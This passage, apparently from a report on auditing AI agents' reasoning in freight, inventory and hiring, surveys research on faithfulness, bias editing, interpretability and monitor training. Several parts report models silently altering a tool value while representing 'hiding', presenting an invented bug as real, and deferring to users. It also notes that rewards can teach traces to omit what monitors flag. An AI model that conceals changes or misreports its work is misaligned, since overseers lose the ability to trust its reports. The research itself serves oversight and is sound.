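If the agent uses a solver, the auditor can rerun it on the saved inputs and should get the same plan or another that costs the same. "A was cheapest on these inputs" is then a faithful reason, because the solver's plan depends only on those inputs. But the agent can still steer the result through the inputs, for instance by adding a €400 "risk surcharge" to an unfamiliar carrier or a rule that excludes a port. The auditor should compare every constraint with company policy and solve the problem again without it to see how much it adds to the cost. In the container's decision record, for example, the deadline is the only reason to prefer rail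 at $5,200 to road at $3,400.

When the agent picks the route itself, recomputing the comparison can show that its stated reason is false, but can't confirm that it is true. If route B is better by the agent's own figures and the agent books A, the stated reason is wrong. If A is better, the importer still needs a counterfactual test, such as raising A's chance of delay, to see whether the agent chose A because of those figures.

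The design that is easier to audit doesn't always perform better. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared similar designs on 1,320 simulated ordering problems, some based on real clothing sales. It used a standard ordering formula instead of a solver. The formula estimates demand from past sales and tops up stock to a target. The scores below are for Gemini 3 Flash. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand with no stock ever left over.

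| Who decides | All problems | Known delivery times, invented demand | Known delivery times, real demand | Orders late or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Formula recommends, model decides | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Model sets inputs, formula decides | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

When delivery times were known, the best design had the model set the inputs and the formula make the decision. This design did much worse when a quarter of orders never arrived, because the formula assumes that every order arrives on time.

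Letting the model override a formula's recommendation is a reasonable compromise for auditing. The record then contains both the recommendation and the model's order, so the auditor can see every departure and its size.

### Checking an override against the records

In one example from Baek and colleagues, the formula recommended ordering nothing because 936 units were already on their way. The model concluded that some of those units belonged to lost orders, cut the total to 390, and ordered 210 more.

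This reason implies that 546 units will never arrive, and an auditor can check that order by order. Suppose the units are three orders of 182, placed six, seven and eight weeks ago with a supplier that has never taken longer than three weeks to deliver. The warehouse's receipts should contain none of them. The carrier's tracking data might show that two of the orders are lost and the third is in customs, in which case the reason is wrong about 182 units.

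The auditor should then replace 936 with 390 in the formula. If the formula recommends about 210, the lost orders explain the whole override. If it recommends 120, the other 90 units need a separate reason. The auditor has to use the records as they stood on the day of the decision, since an unexpected order in week nine doesn't make the decision in week eight unreasonable.

Checking only overrides would miss cases where the model should have intervened and didn't. Baek and colleagues also had 69 people play the ordering game, and in one version players saw the model's recommendation before deciding. The model didn't always detect when orders went missing, and in later rounds players ordered more than it recommended. A program that lists overdue orders would catch this kind of omission without reading the trace.

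### Why not the other route?

A planner who doubts a route usually wants to know why the truck isn't taking a different one, rather than to see the whole calculation. An answer to "why A and not B?" is called a contrastive explanation. A solver can produce one by forcing B into the plan, finding the best plan that includes it, and comparing that with the original plan.

Suppose the importer's truck has five deliveries and goes to customer Y first, although customer X is closer. The planner asks why. The best route that starts with X is 25 minutes shorter, but the truck would reach Y at 10:00, and Y stops accepting deliveries at 9:30. The planner can check that deadline herself, or phone Y and ask for an extension.

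*RouteExplainer* (Kikuta, Ikeuchi and colleagues, 2024) automates this process. It keeps the route up to the disputed leg, replaces that leg with the alternative, and has a solver plan the rest. It then compares the two routes on measures such as total travel time and the share of remaining stops that the vehicle can still reach in time. A classifier labels each leg by whether it mainly shortens the route or meets a deadline, and GPT-4 writes up the comparison.

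The accuracy of the comparison depends on the solver. An exact solver finds the best alternative, so the difference in cost is the true cost of changing the route at that point. Many practical solvers use shortcuts that find a good route quickly without proving that it is the best, so they can miss a better alternative and make the planner's suggestion look worse than it is.

The labels aren't guaranteed to give the real reason for each leg, because a solver minimises the total for the whole route and doesn't assign each leg a purpose. Kikuta and colleagues wrote rules for assigning one and trained the classifier to reproduce them. Its macro-F1 score, which weights rare and common labels equally, was 85% to 90% on most of their four sets of routing problems. They assessed the written explanations only qualitatively, on a tourist route, which is weak support for using them in freight.

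The software can explain a route from any source, including one that an agent picked without a solver. It explains such a route after the fact, which may help the planner without showing why the agent picked it. An auditor learns more when a forced alternative is cheaper and meets every deadline, because this disproves any claim that the agent found the cheapest route.

### Why the route changed

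A planner may also want to know why today's route differs from the usual one. Hundreds of roads may be slow on a given day, but most will be irrelevant to the change. *Why is My Route Different Today?* (Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to find a small set of delays that is enough to explain it.

Each stretch of road e has a travel time ℓ(e) when clear and u(e) in today's traffic. The method assigns each stretch a time w(e) and minimises the total delay it has to assume,

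Σ τ(e) × (w(e) − ℓ(e)),

where τ(e) sets how heavily a delay on that stretch counts. The answer must meet two conditions. Each w(e) must lie between ℓ(e) and u(e), so that the explanation never assumes more delay than there is. Today's route must also remain a fastest route under the assumed times. To enforce this, the program gives every junction a number that works like an earliest arrival time. Between the two ends of any stretch, that number can't rise by more than the stretch's travel time, and along today's route it must rise by exactly that much.

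Every expression here is linear, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. Finding the smallest number of delayed roads would be far harder. Schild and colleagues avoid that problem by allowing the explanation to use part of a delay.

In one of their examples, a bypass takes 100 minutes, and the usual route follows any one of ten parallel roads to a bridge and then crosses it. Each road takes 49 minutes when clear and 51 today, and so does the bridge, so the usual route now takes 102 minutes instead of 98 and the bypass is faster. Two minutes of delay on the bridge alone would make the usual route as slow as the bypass. Explaining the detour by delays on the roads instead would require two minutes on each of the ten, or 20 in total, so the method selects the bridge. On a real map of Seattle, it attributes a detour along the I-90 motorway to traffic on the Route 520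 bridge.

The method guarantees that the named delays are enough to justify the detour, but not that the detour depends on them. If the bridge clears but the ten roads stay slow, the usual way takes 51 + 49 = 100 minutes, and the bypass is still as fast as any other route. To say that the driver would have gone the usual way if not for the bridge delay, someone has to remove that delay from the data and recalculate the route.

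Schild and colleagues compared their method with a simpler one that lists every delayed road on the route that would be fastest if roads were clear, then does the same for the next fastest, until today's route comes out fastest. They proved that when road closures cause the detour, their list never includes a road that the simpler list leaves out. They have no such proof for ordinary delays, but their lists were usually much shorter in tests on several regions.

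The importer could use prices instead of minutes to find out which surcharges diverted its containers from the usual port. But the method explains only a single cheapest path, so it wouldn't cover a plan in which several loads compete for space on one truck.

### True reasons for bad orders

An agent that runs up high costs may have misread the situation, or it may have read it correctly and ordered badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026) built a simulated importer to tell these failures apart. Each week for 26 weeks, the agent receives noisy signs of six hidden conditions, such as port congestion or a failing supplier. It then decides how much to order and must write down its reasons. Sea freight normally costs about $4 a unit, air freight costs $15, and each unit of unmet demand costs $20.

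The researchers compared the agent's costs with those of two reference programs. One tops up stock to a fixed level and ignores every warning sign. The other sees exactly what the agent sees, calculates how likely each hidden condition is, simulates about 200 possible futures, and picks the cheapest option from a short menu. An agent's skill is the share of the gap between them that it closes:

skill = (cost of simple program − cost of agent) / (cost of simple program − cost of informed program)

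In one simulated half-year, the simple program spent $9,101, the informed program $6,932 and Claude Sonnet 5 $8,539, so Claude's skill was 562 / 2,169, or about 0.26. The informed program has an advantage because it uses the simulation's true probabilities, while the agent gets only a description in words.

Four models each ran through 50 simulations. A smaller language model read their weekly reasons and noted which conditions they named as current problems.

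| Model | Problems noticed | Average skill | Weeks with a correctly named problem in which stock ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.62 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.49 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | −0.13 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | −0.23 | 26% |

The models detected nearly the same share of problems, usually within a week, but two of them spent more on average than a program that detected nothing. The last column is a poor guide to quality because, as Deb and Krishnan point out, the worst weeks are easier to detect and more likely to cause stockouts, and an agent can avoid stockouts by overpaying for protection.

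Two of the traces show how a correct diagnosis can lead to a bad ordering decision. Claude correctly identified congestion at the port. Six weeks later it had no stock left but ordered nothing, reasoning that 104 units in transit gave it "roughly 4–5 weeks of cover". Those units were stuck behind the same congestion. Demand had also risen to about 30 a week, so they would have lasted only three and a half weeks even if they had all arrived that day. DeepSeek correctly identified a canal closure, then ordered 80 units on top of 117 in transit. Together these came to nearly ten weeks of normal demand, while the closure lasted two weeks.

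A reviewer who checked only whether the port was congested or the canal closed would have approved both orders. Comparing the order quantities with weekly demand and realistic arrival dates reveals the errors.

These results come from one run of each model per simulation and a single product. GPT-5.4's traces still suggest another check, looking for problems that the agent names but does not act on. In 87% of the simulations with a price spike, GPT-5.4 never fixed its freight rate in advance, even though it mentioned the spikes in its reasons.

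### Orders that hardly respond to costs

An agent may also cite a cost that has little effect on what it orders. The classic test is the newsvendor problem, in which someone buys stock for a single selling period and unsold stock is worthless. Suppose an item costs €3 and sells for €12, and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200. Each missed sale forgoes €9 of profit and each unsold item loses €3, so the best order is 150 units, which covers demand 75% of the time. People tend to order too close to the average demand of 100.

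Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, tested five models on this problem and measured the pull towards the average with a factor α:

order = average + (1 − α) × (best order − average)

An order of 120 in the example above gives α = 0.6. At α = 1, the agent orders the average whatever the profit margin. GPT-4o scored 1 and 0.925 under two wordings of the task, and GPT-4.1 scored 0.405. DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.375, so it ordered on the wrong side of the average. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull toward the average. A prompt that encouraged slower, more reflective thinking reduced α for Qwen-2.5-72B from 0.70 to about 0.26.

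These models are from 2024 and 2025, but Baek and colleagues found a related weakness in the newer Gemini 3 Flash. They varied the profit on a sale from one to 19 times the cost of holding a unit for one period. Across that range, the share of periods with stock left over rose from 47% to 60% with the formula, but only from 74% to 76% with the model working alone.

Zhao and colleagues measured orders but did not grade the stated reasons, so we can't tell from their results how often a model misdescribes its own ordering. The results do suggest a counterfactual test for the importer. If its agent writes that it is ordering generously "because running out is expensive", the importer can lower the cost of running out in the data and see whether the order falls.

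### Different orders from the same facts

Recomputing one decision is also weak evidence of how the agent would behave on another run. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues studied this in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) using the Beer Game, a teaching exercise in which a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each order from the next company up the chain. Only the retailer sees what customers buy. The researchers gave each role to an agent and ran the same 25 weeks 30 times.

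| Model | Average cost | Worst run | Standard deviation as a share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |

Qwen's average was 77% below that of student teams who had played the same game. A company that looked only at averages could miss that Qwen's orders varied between identical runs. The variation grew over time and towards the factory, and it persisted even when customers bought exactly four units every week. Taking the most common of 10 or 100 answers didn't help. Long and colleagues conclude that the model lacks a stable ordering policy, so extra samples repeat its errors.

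This makes local reasons hard to judge. A factory agent might write that demand is rising, and the orders it receives would support that, even if customers were still buying four units a week and the increase came from other agents' orders. An auditor with only the factory's records would accept the reason, so a company that runs several agents should be able to link their records.

Good results on one task don't always carry over to another. In Zhao and colleagues' version of the Beer Game, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which did best on the newsvendor problem, magnified swings in demand more than any other model.

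In Long and colleagues' experiments, a hard limit on spending reduced average costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. The limit is also easy to audit, since a program can check every order against the budget.

### What recomputing can't settle

Forecasts are the largest gap in these checks. In one of Baek and colleagues' simulations, demand averaged about 100 units throughout. After a week of 145, Gemini wrote that the average had risen to "approximately 130+" and forecast 145 to 150 for the next week. Sales in the next two weeks were 115 and 89. Sales as high as 145 occur by chance in about one week in 28, so Gemini had treated random variation as a trend. In another simulation, sales jumped to 273 after never exceeding 137, and Gemini correctly concluded that demand had shifted. Both traces contain accurate sales figures and similar reasoning.

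An auditor can rarely prove a single forecast wrong, but can check many of them together. Of 200 loads to which the agent gave a 0.30 chance of delay, about 60 should arrive late, though any number from 47 to 73 could easily be due to chance. If 85 are late, the estimates are too low. But the importer will have results only for the routes it used. If the agent overestimates delays on route B and never books it, the auditor won't be able to find the mistake in the importer's own records.

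Judgements about suppliers can agree with the records and still be wrong. In STOCKTAKE, the supplier's scorecard is deliberately one grade too high. An agent that calls the supplier reliable and cites the scorecard has given a reason that matches its evidence. The importer would need another source, such as its own delivery receipts or an inspection, to find the error.

A solver also can't include a preference that nobody has written down. Suppose the importer's agent keeps booking B for loads like the valves, although A is €100 cheaper on average. The auditor can calculate that B makes sense if lateness costs more than €3,500, and ask the planner whether losing this customer's goodwill would cost the extra €500. But the agent may be favouring a familiar carrier, which would produce the same bookings. Changing the carriers' names in the data would help distinguish the two explanations. If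 the preference affects which driver gets the work, the company may also owe the driver an explanation.

Negotiated prices are even harder to check, because they depend partly on what the agent wrote to the carrier. If the agent accepted €4,900 after three messages, no solver can calculate whether a fourth would have brought the price down to €4,600. Asking the carrier again next week won't settle it, since market prices may have changed. The importer should save the full exchange and give the agent written limits that a program can check, such as a maximum price and a minimum number of quotes.

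## Checks and remedies that need access to the model itself

The wholesaler and the importer can run every test described so far without access to the model's internals, by changing its inputs and comparing its outputs. Someone who has the model's parameters can also inspect and alter its internal calculations. That person could stop a factor from influencing decisions, or train the model to cite the factor in its traces. The first remedy could change the decision about the rejected applicant, but the second would only add her career break to the reasons given in the trace.

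### Directions inside a model

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the token's state is a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. Just as two numbers locate a point on a sheet of paper, an activation locates a point in a space with thousands of dimensions.

Many concepts seem to correspond to directions in this space. For example, a text's activations tend to lie further along a certain direction when it is about a woman than when it is about a man. If v is an activation and u is a direction of length 1, the position of v along u is its projection, ⟨v, u⟩, which is calculated by multiplying the matching numbers in v and u and adding up the results.

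### Moving every applicant to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks used directions for race and gender to reduce the hiring gaps that their realistic prompts had produced. The technique, affine concept editing, has four steps, which they carried out separately at each layer.

They first ran the model on invented scenarios about people whose race or gender was clear from the text, and averaged the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋. They then took the difference and scaled it:

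d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + ε)

Here σ is how much each number in the list normally varies, and it keeps numbers that vary widely on any text from dominating the result. The constant ε is 0.0001 and prevents division by zero. Scaling d to length 1 gives the direction u.

The third step finds the point halfway between the two groups along that direction:

b = ½ (⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩)

Finally, while the model reads a résumé, the software moves every activation v to the midpoint:

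v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

It subtracts one such correction for race and another for gender, at every token and every layer.

Suppose an activation has two numbers instead of thousands. Let u be (0.6, 0.8), and let the group averages have projections of 6 and 2, so b is 4. An applicant's activation of (5, 2.5) has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 5. This is 1 more than b, so the edit subtracts u once, which leaves (4.4, 1.7), with a projection of 4. An applicant whose projection started at 2.5 would also end up at 4. The two applicants then no longer differ along u, but everything at right angles to u stays the same.

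Karvonen and Marks tried the simpler method of setting the projection to zero, but it damaged the Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers.

With the midpoint edit, the gaps in interview rates typically fell below 1 percentage point and never exceeded 2.5. Before the edit, Mistral Small 24B had favoured Black applicants by 11 points in one setting. The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. In settings that already had little bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points. For the wholesaler's 400 applicants, that would be a net change of about seven invitations, though more individual decisions could change if some offset each other.

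The researchers built the race direction from scenarios that revealed race openly, but the edit also reduced the gaps linked to college names on résumés without applicants' names. The models therefore seem to represent race in much the same way whether they infer it from a college or from a name.

### What the edit proves about a decision

If moving activations along the race direction shrinks the gap, whatever that direction represents was influencing the decisions. None of the models' traces mentioned race, so reading them could not have provided this evidence about the cause.

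It is less certain that the direction represents only race, because an average over many texts can include any other difference between the groups. The edit also covers only the attributes someone thought to include, and a gap of up to 2.5 points remained after it.

It also does not fully explain any one decision. Suppose the wholesaler ran an open-weight model, built a direction for career breaks in the same way, and ran the inventory analyst's CV with and without the edit. If rejections fell from 18 in 20 without the edit to 4 in 20 with it, the direction mattered to her case. This test avoids the side effects of rewriting the CV. But the career-break direction might also carry information about experience, and the result would not show how much the missing fifth year or the forecasting software had affected the decision.

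### Present but not used

A check that takes less work is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. The wholesaler could train one to detect whether the CV the agent is reading contains a career break.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model used it. Any model that processes a CV in detail will probably represent the applicant's dates of employment, apparent sex and home town, whether or not they affect the decision. If a vendor reports that a probe can detect sex with 99% accuracy, an auditor should test whether sex influences the decision before concluding that the model discriminates. If the probe detects nothing, the information may still be present in a form that this kind of classifier can't detect.

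A concept can be present in a model's activations even when the model is not using it for the task. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given passages in a language that the text never named, such as Spanish. The concept "Spanish" was detectable in the activations during every task. The researchers then replaced it with "French". When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Only the author question depended on the representation, though it was equally visible in both tasks.

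### What a model can put into words

That experiment comes from a larger study of which internal information a model can report. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example that people adjust their posture without noticing but can describe a plan they are making. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar division in Claude models.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, finds a direction for every token in the model's vocabulary. It measures how a small change in the activation h at layer ℓ changes the activation at the final layer, for the current token and later ones, and averages this over a thousand texts:

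J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The model already has a matrix, W, that converts final activations into a score for each possible next token. Applying both to an activation, as W J h, produces a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. (The full version also rescales the numbers.)

The list can contain words that never appear in the text. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8, and "spider" appears in the list at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became 6, so the model had done a step of reasoning without writing it down. Similar swaps changed the answer as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

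These reportable representations account for no more than 10% of the variation in the model's activations. To test whether the model could also report the rest, the researchers asked it to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split each concept's representation into a reportable part, which made up about 6% to 7% of its variation, and the remaining 93%. Swapping the reportable part for another item's put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in only 5% of trials.

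A trace can therefore omit a factor for two reasons. The model may hold the factor in a form it could report but write something else, or the factor may act through processing that the model cannot readily describe. In the second case, telling the model to list every influence won't reveal the factor. The study did not test hiring, so nobody knows which reason explains the missing references to race, or would explain a trace that fails to mention a career break.

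The researchers found clear cases of information that the model could report but had not written down. In one safety test, a tool returned a wrong value, and Claude Opus 4.6 replaced it with the correct one without saying so. The lens showed "hiding" when the model called the tool and "secret" just after the wrong value arrived. If the importer's agent changed a carrier's quote in this way, the log would show the mismatch. The lens might also show that the model represented the change as something to conceal, although a word in the list is weak evidence of intent.

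Another reason to distrust after-the-fact explanations is that questions affect which concepts become reportable. The model read the same passage after being asked either to predict the next word or to name its part of speech. It predicted an adjective in the first case, but "adjective" appeared in the lens only in the second. So when a personnel manager asks the agent whether the career break mattered, the question may make the career break reportable even if it wasn't when the agent made the decision.

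The lens has serious limits. It reads single tokens, so "career break" would appear at best as two separate words, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. It also doesn't show how concepts are connected. "Gap" and "reject" could appear together whether or not the gap caused the rejection, and only an intervention would show whether it did.

### Training a model to cite what influenced it

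If a model can report a factor but doesn't, training might change that. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) judge a chain of thought by whether it helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were different.

The method starts with the hint test. A second language model, the simulator, sees the hinted question, the chain of thought and the answer, and predicts what the original model would have answered without the hint. If the prediction is right, the chain of thought passes. If it is wrong, the original model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to state that the hint influenced it and produce a version that passes. Training then makes the passing versions more likely and the failing ones less likely, for up to six rounds.

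In one example, a user asked whether it was unacceptable to eat her husband's last doughnut and said she thought the answer was no. Before training, gpt-oss-120b agreed with her and called the act minor. After training, it argued that the act was unacceptable, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered no. The answer was the same, but the trace now showed that the model was deferring to the user.

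On a set of logic questions, the share of influenced answers that the simulator detected rose from 12% to 87%, while false alarms stayed below 3%. This is much better than Mehta's instruction to report hints, which produced false reports on most questions that had no hint. Across four datasets, the G-mean (the square root of sensitivity times specificity) rose by 31 to 48 points. The 35-point gain in accuracy given in the abstract is a gain in G-mean. The models usually lost 1 or 2 points of accuracy on the questions themselves.

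The gains were much smaller without planted hints. Hase and Potts also trained models on related questions written by a language model, such as one asking for the least likely option instead of the most likely. The simulator's accuracy improved by only about 2 points, and on two of the four datasets the improvement came from more consistent answers rather than more informative reasoning. Neither kind of training helped with the other kind of question. This is discouraging for the wholesaler, which wants traces that predict how its agent would treat a slightly different CV.

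Training also did little for hints against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. The G-mean for these rose from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an answer. A career break counts against an applicant, so it may belong with the difficult cases, though it also counts in favour of "reject", one of the agent's two answers.

Hase and Potts say they aim for faithfulness, but the training rewards any sentence that makes the simulator's prediction correct, so they have shown only a gain in monitorability.

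### What a higher monitorability score can show

*Learning to Be Monitored* (October 2026) trained models on a wider range of material, including added facts, suggested answers and pressure to deceive, and compared three methods. The first fine-tunes the model on responses that a copy of it wrote with extra guidance about disclosing influences. The second trains the model on its own responses, which the guided copy scores token by token. The third uses reinforcement learning to reward the model when it both follows an influence and cites it.

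The study also examined what the usual score can be used to prove. In the inventory analyst's case, the career break caused at least 83% of the rejections (R = 0.83). Three of the 18 rejection traces (17%) cited the break, which gave a score of 0.2.

That figure turns out to be an upper bound. It assumes that all three citations were in traces of rejections the break had caused. They might instead have been in traces of rejections that would have happened anyway. If c is the share of traces that cite the factor, the true rate of disclosure among the rejections it caused lies between

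max(0, (c + R − 1) / R) and min(1, c / R).

For the analyst, the range is 0 to 0.2. If 12 of the 18 traces had cited the break, the range would be 0.6 to 0.8. More runs would not reduce this range to a single value, because no run shows what the agent would have done on the same occasion without the break. The two bounds are equal if the agent never rejects the CV when the break is removed, or if none or all of the traces cite the break.

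The researchers multiplied each bound by specificity to get a score out of 100, and tested every trained model with three monitors.

| Model | Change in score, upper bound | Change in score, lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | +2.8 to +8.9 | +2.9 to +13.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.0 to +5.8 | +0.1 to +6.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | +2.8 to +30.5 | −0.2 to +25.1 |

The average score rose on the upper bound in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and on the lower bound in 26. Results on individual tasks were less consistent. On one task, Qwen3.5-4B gained 12.5 points on the upper bound but lost 6.2 on the lower. A supplier that published only the upper figure could therefore report progress where there may have been none. The researchers caution that higher scores do not establish better faithfulness, and they did not test models instructed to hide their reasons.

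The reinforcement learning reward gives a response 4 points if the model follows the influence and cites it, but nothing if it does neither. A hiring company that copied this scheme for career breaks would reward its agent for rejecting applicants over them, as long as the trace cited the break. Rewarding traces that pass a monitor can also make them less informative, because a model can earn the reward by leaving out whatever the monitor would flag.

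Training a model to reflect on its conduct may improve what it does as well as what it reports. Gurnee and colleagues interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks and trained it to write about the principles that applied. They then tested it without interruptions on 27 cases in which an agent had failed to find a software bug, invented one and had to summarise its progress. On a scale where 1 means presenting the invented bug as real, the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the ethical concepts that training had added to the model's activations, the score rose back to 0.22. An importer would value the same honesty in an agent's report on a failed booking, but nobody has tested the method on such reports.

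### Who can run these checks

Reading or editing activations requires access to the model's parameters, and training requires either that access or a service that can update them. Most employers and shippers have neither. They send text to a provider's interface and get text back, often without the raw chain of thought. Karvonen and Marks edited only open-weight models and tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini through prompts. Both training studies also used open-weight models, while Gurnee and colleagues had internal access to the Anthropic models they studied. Outsiders can use their lens on some open models through Neuronpedia, a public website, but cannot repeat the main experiments on Claude.

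The wholesaler could switch to an open-weight model. Computing costs need not be an obstacle, since Hase and Potts provide a small training run that costs about $6.25 and takes two and a half hours. But that run uses exam questions, so the wholesaler would need staff who could build and check an equivalent for CVs. It would also have to confirm that the open model screens applicants as well as the hosted one. Results from an open model are weak evidence about a hosted model, because each has its own activations and biases.

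The importer has less to gain, because it can already check most of its agent's reasons against prices and dates.

An employer that stays with a hosted model can ask its supplier to run the internal checks. It should ask for results on its own prompt, along with the model version, the factors tested and the gap that remained after any edit. The employer can then repeat the paired test through the ordinary interface, which is how Karvonen and Marks measured whether their edit had worked.

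An outside auditor with access to the supplier's systems would be more independent than the supplier. The auditor would need the employer's prompt and job descriptions, and the supplier would have to let the auditor inspect a model it normally keeps secret. Invented CVs would be enough for most of this work, so the employer wouldn't have to send real applicants' files to the auditor or the supplier.

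## How people and automated reviewers use the traces

Most employers can't inspect the model, so their main safeguard is a person who reads the agent's recommendation and reasoning before anyone acts on them. Laws that require human oversight assume this person will notice bad decisions. Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss them and that seeing the AI's reasoning can make people more likely to agree with the AI.

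### Reviewers who follow a biased recommendation

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) gave 528 people in the US a simulated screening task. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other.

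Without AI recommendations, participants favoured the White candidates 49% of the time for high-status jobs and 41% for low-status ones. When a simulated AI recommended only the two White candidates for a high-status job, participants favoured them 90% of the time, and when it recommended only the other two, participants favoured those 91% of the time. For low-status jobs, they followed equally one-sided recommendations about 85% of the time.

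The 90% figure comes from this extreme condition, although Kitahara and Yamaguchi attribute it to moderately biased AI. In the moderate condition, which the researchers based on the behaviour of real models, participants matched the AI's rate. For high-status jobs, the AI favoured White candidates 74% of the time and participants did so 75% of the time.

Participants who rated the AI's advice as poor were still strongly influenced by it. When it recommended only non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates than when they saw no advice. Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before screening. This seemed to shift their choices by up to 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

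Participants had little reason to resist the recommendations, because the candidates were nearly equal and nobody could spot a racial pattern in two biased sets of five résumés. The recommendations also came without explanations. The researchers discarded 345 of 2,300 trials because participants had picked the unsuitable candidate, but an employer can't discard decisions by inattentive reviewers.

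Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short. The experiment supports this claim for cases where the human sees the recommendation before deciding, but it doesn't show whether a reviewer who decides first would do better.

### Whether reasoning helps people catch mistakes

In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants agreed with an AI in 88.7% of their final decisions when they saw no reasoning and 90.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. In another phase, participants had information about "personality fit" that they knew the AI lacked, and they agreed with it in 77.3% of decisions without reasoning and 81.7% with reasoning. Brief reasoning had almost the same effect as extensive reasoning.

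These increases are small, and agreeing with an AI is a mistake only when the AI is wrong. The result with the extra information is more worrying, because participants had a good reason to overrule the AI but did so less often after reading its reasoning.

Readers catch some kinds of error. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI explanation of whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted an error in some of the explanations.

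| Planted error | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| None | 15.5% |
| Missing step or premise | 39.4% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |

Readers who missed an error trusted the explanation about as much as those who read an error-free one. Confident wording made errors harder to catch. Readers reported an error in 40.5% of explanations with words such as "clearly" and 50.4% of those with words such as "might", but trusted both kinds about equally.

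The experiment probably overstates how many errors a busy recruiter would catch, because Park and colleagues asked every reader directly whether the reasoning contained an error. The inventory analyst's trace is also harder to fault than the experiment's explanations with missing steps, because its conclusion follows from the reasons it gives.

Other evidence is more favourable to explanations. Wilson and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people less likely to follow bad advice, and one in which they were more valuable on difficult tasks, but note that the benefit often depends on the type of explanation. The results are probably mixed because reasoning helps when it contains a mistake the reader can check. A recruiter can check "four years of inventory work" against the CV, but can't check a factor the reasoning doesn't mention.

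### Finding the sentence that mattered

A reviewer with little time might look for the sentence that decided the outcome. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a trace's text reveals which steps matter. They used language models as readers, so the results are only indirect evidence about people.

They took small models' solutions to maths problems and split them into steps. At each step, they had the model finish the solution 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached its original answer. The importance of a step is

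importance = share reaching that answer with the step − share reaching it without the step.

The second share comes from restarting the model just before the step, so it may write something similar again. The researchers called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the share by more than 10 percentage points. Only about 2% of steps qualified. In one solution, the model twice wondered whether it had made an error. The first time had no effect, but the second raised the share from about 52% to 94%.

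Judge models couldn't reliably tell such steps apart. Even the best judge without special training scored only one-ninth of the highest score that measurement noise allowed. The researchers then trained models for the task and looked at the 0.5% of steps these models ranked highest. Of those steps, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with a wrong answer, compared with 8% to 16% in solutions with a correct answer.

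A step can score low and still be necessary. If the model would almost always do a certain calculation, writing it down barely changes the odds, even though the answer depends on it. The measure therefore finds turning points but can miss necessary routine work.

A reviewer can still check whether each sentence in a trace is true, but shouldn't record a sentence as the deciding reason just because it reads like one. The wholesaler usually can't repeat this measurement on a hosted model, because it requires seeing the raw chain of thought and having the model continue from the middle of it. Changing the CV and running the agent again is more practical.

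### Judge models that review whole runs

Few employers could read every trace from an agent that screened 10,000 applicants a month, so employers may want a second language model to review them. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested such reviewers on a simulated customer-support desk that handled refunds. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted fault each, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check.

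One judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Four of the six types of fault left the reply unchanged, yet the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with those faults. This looks like partial success until one compares it with the same runs before the fault was planted:

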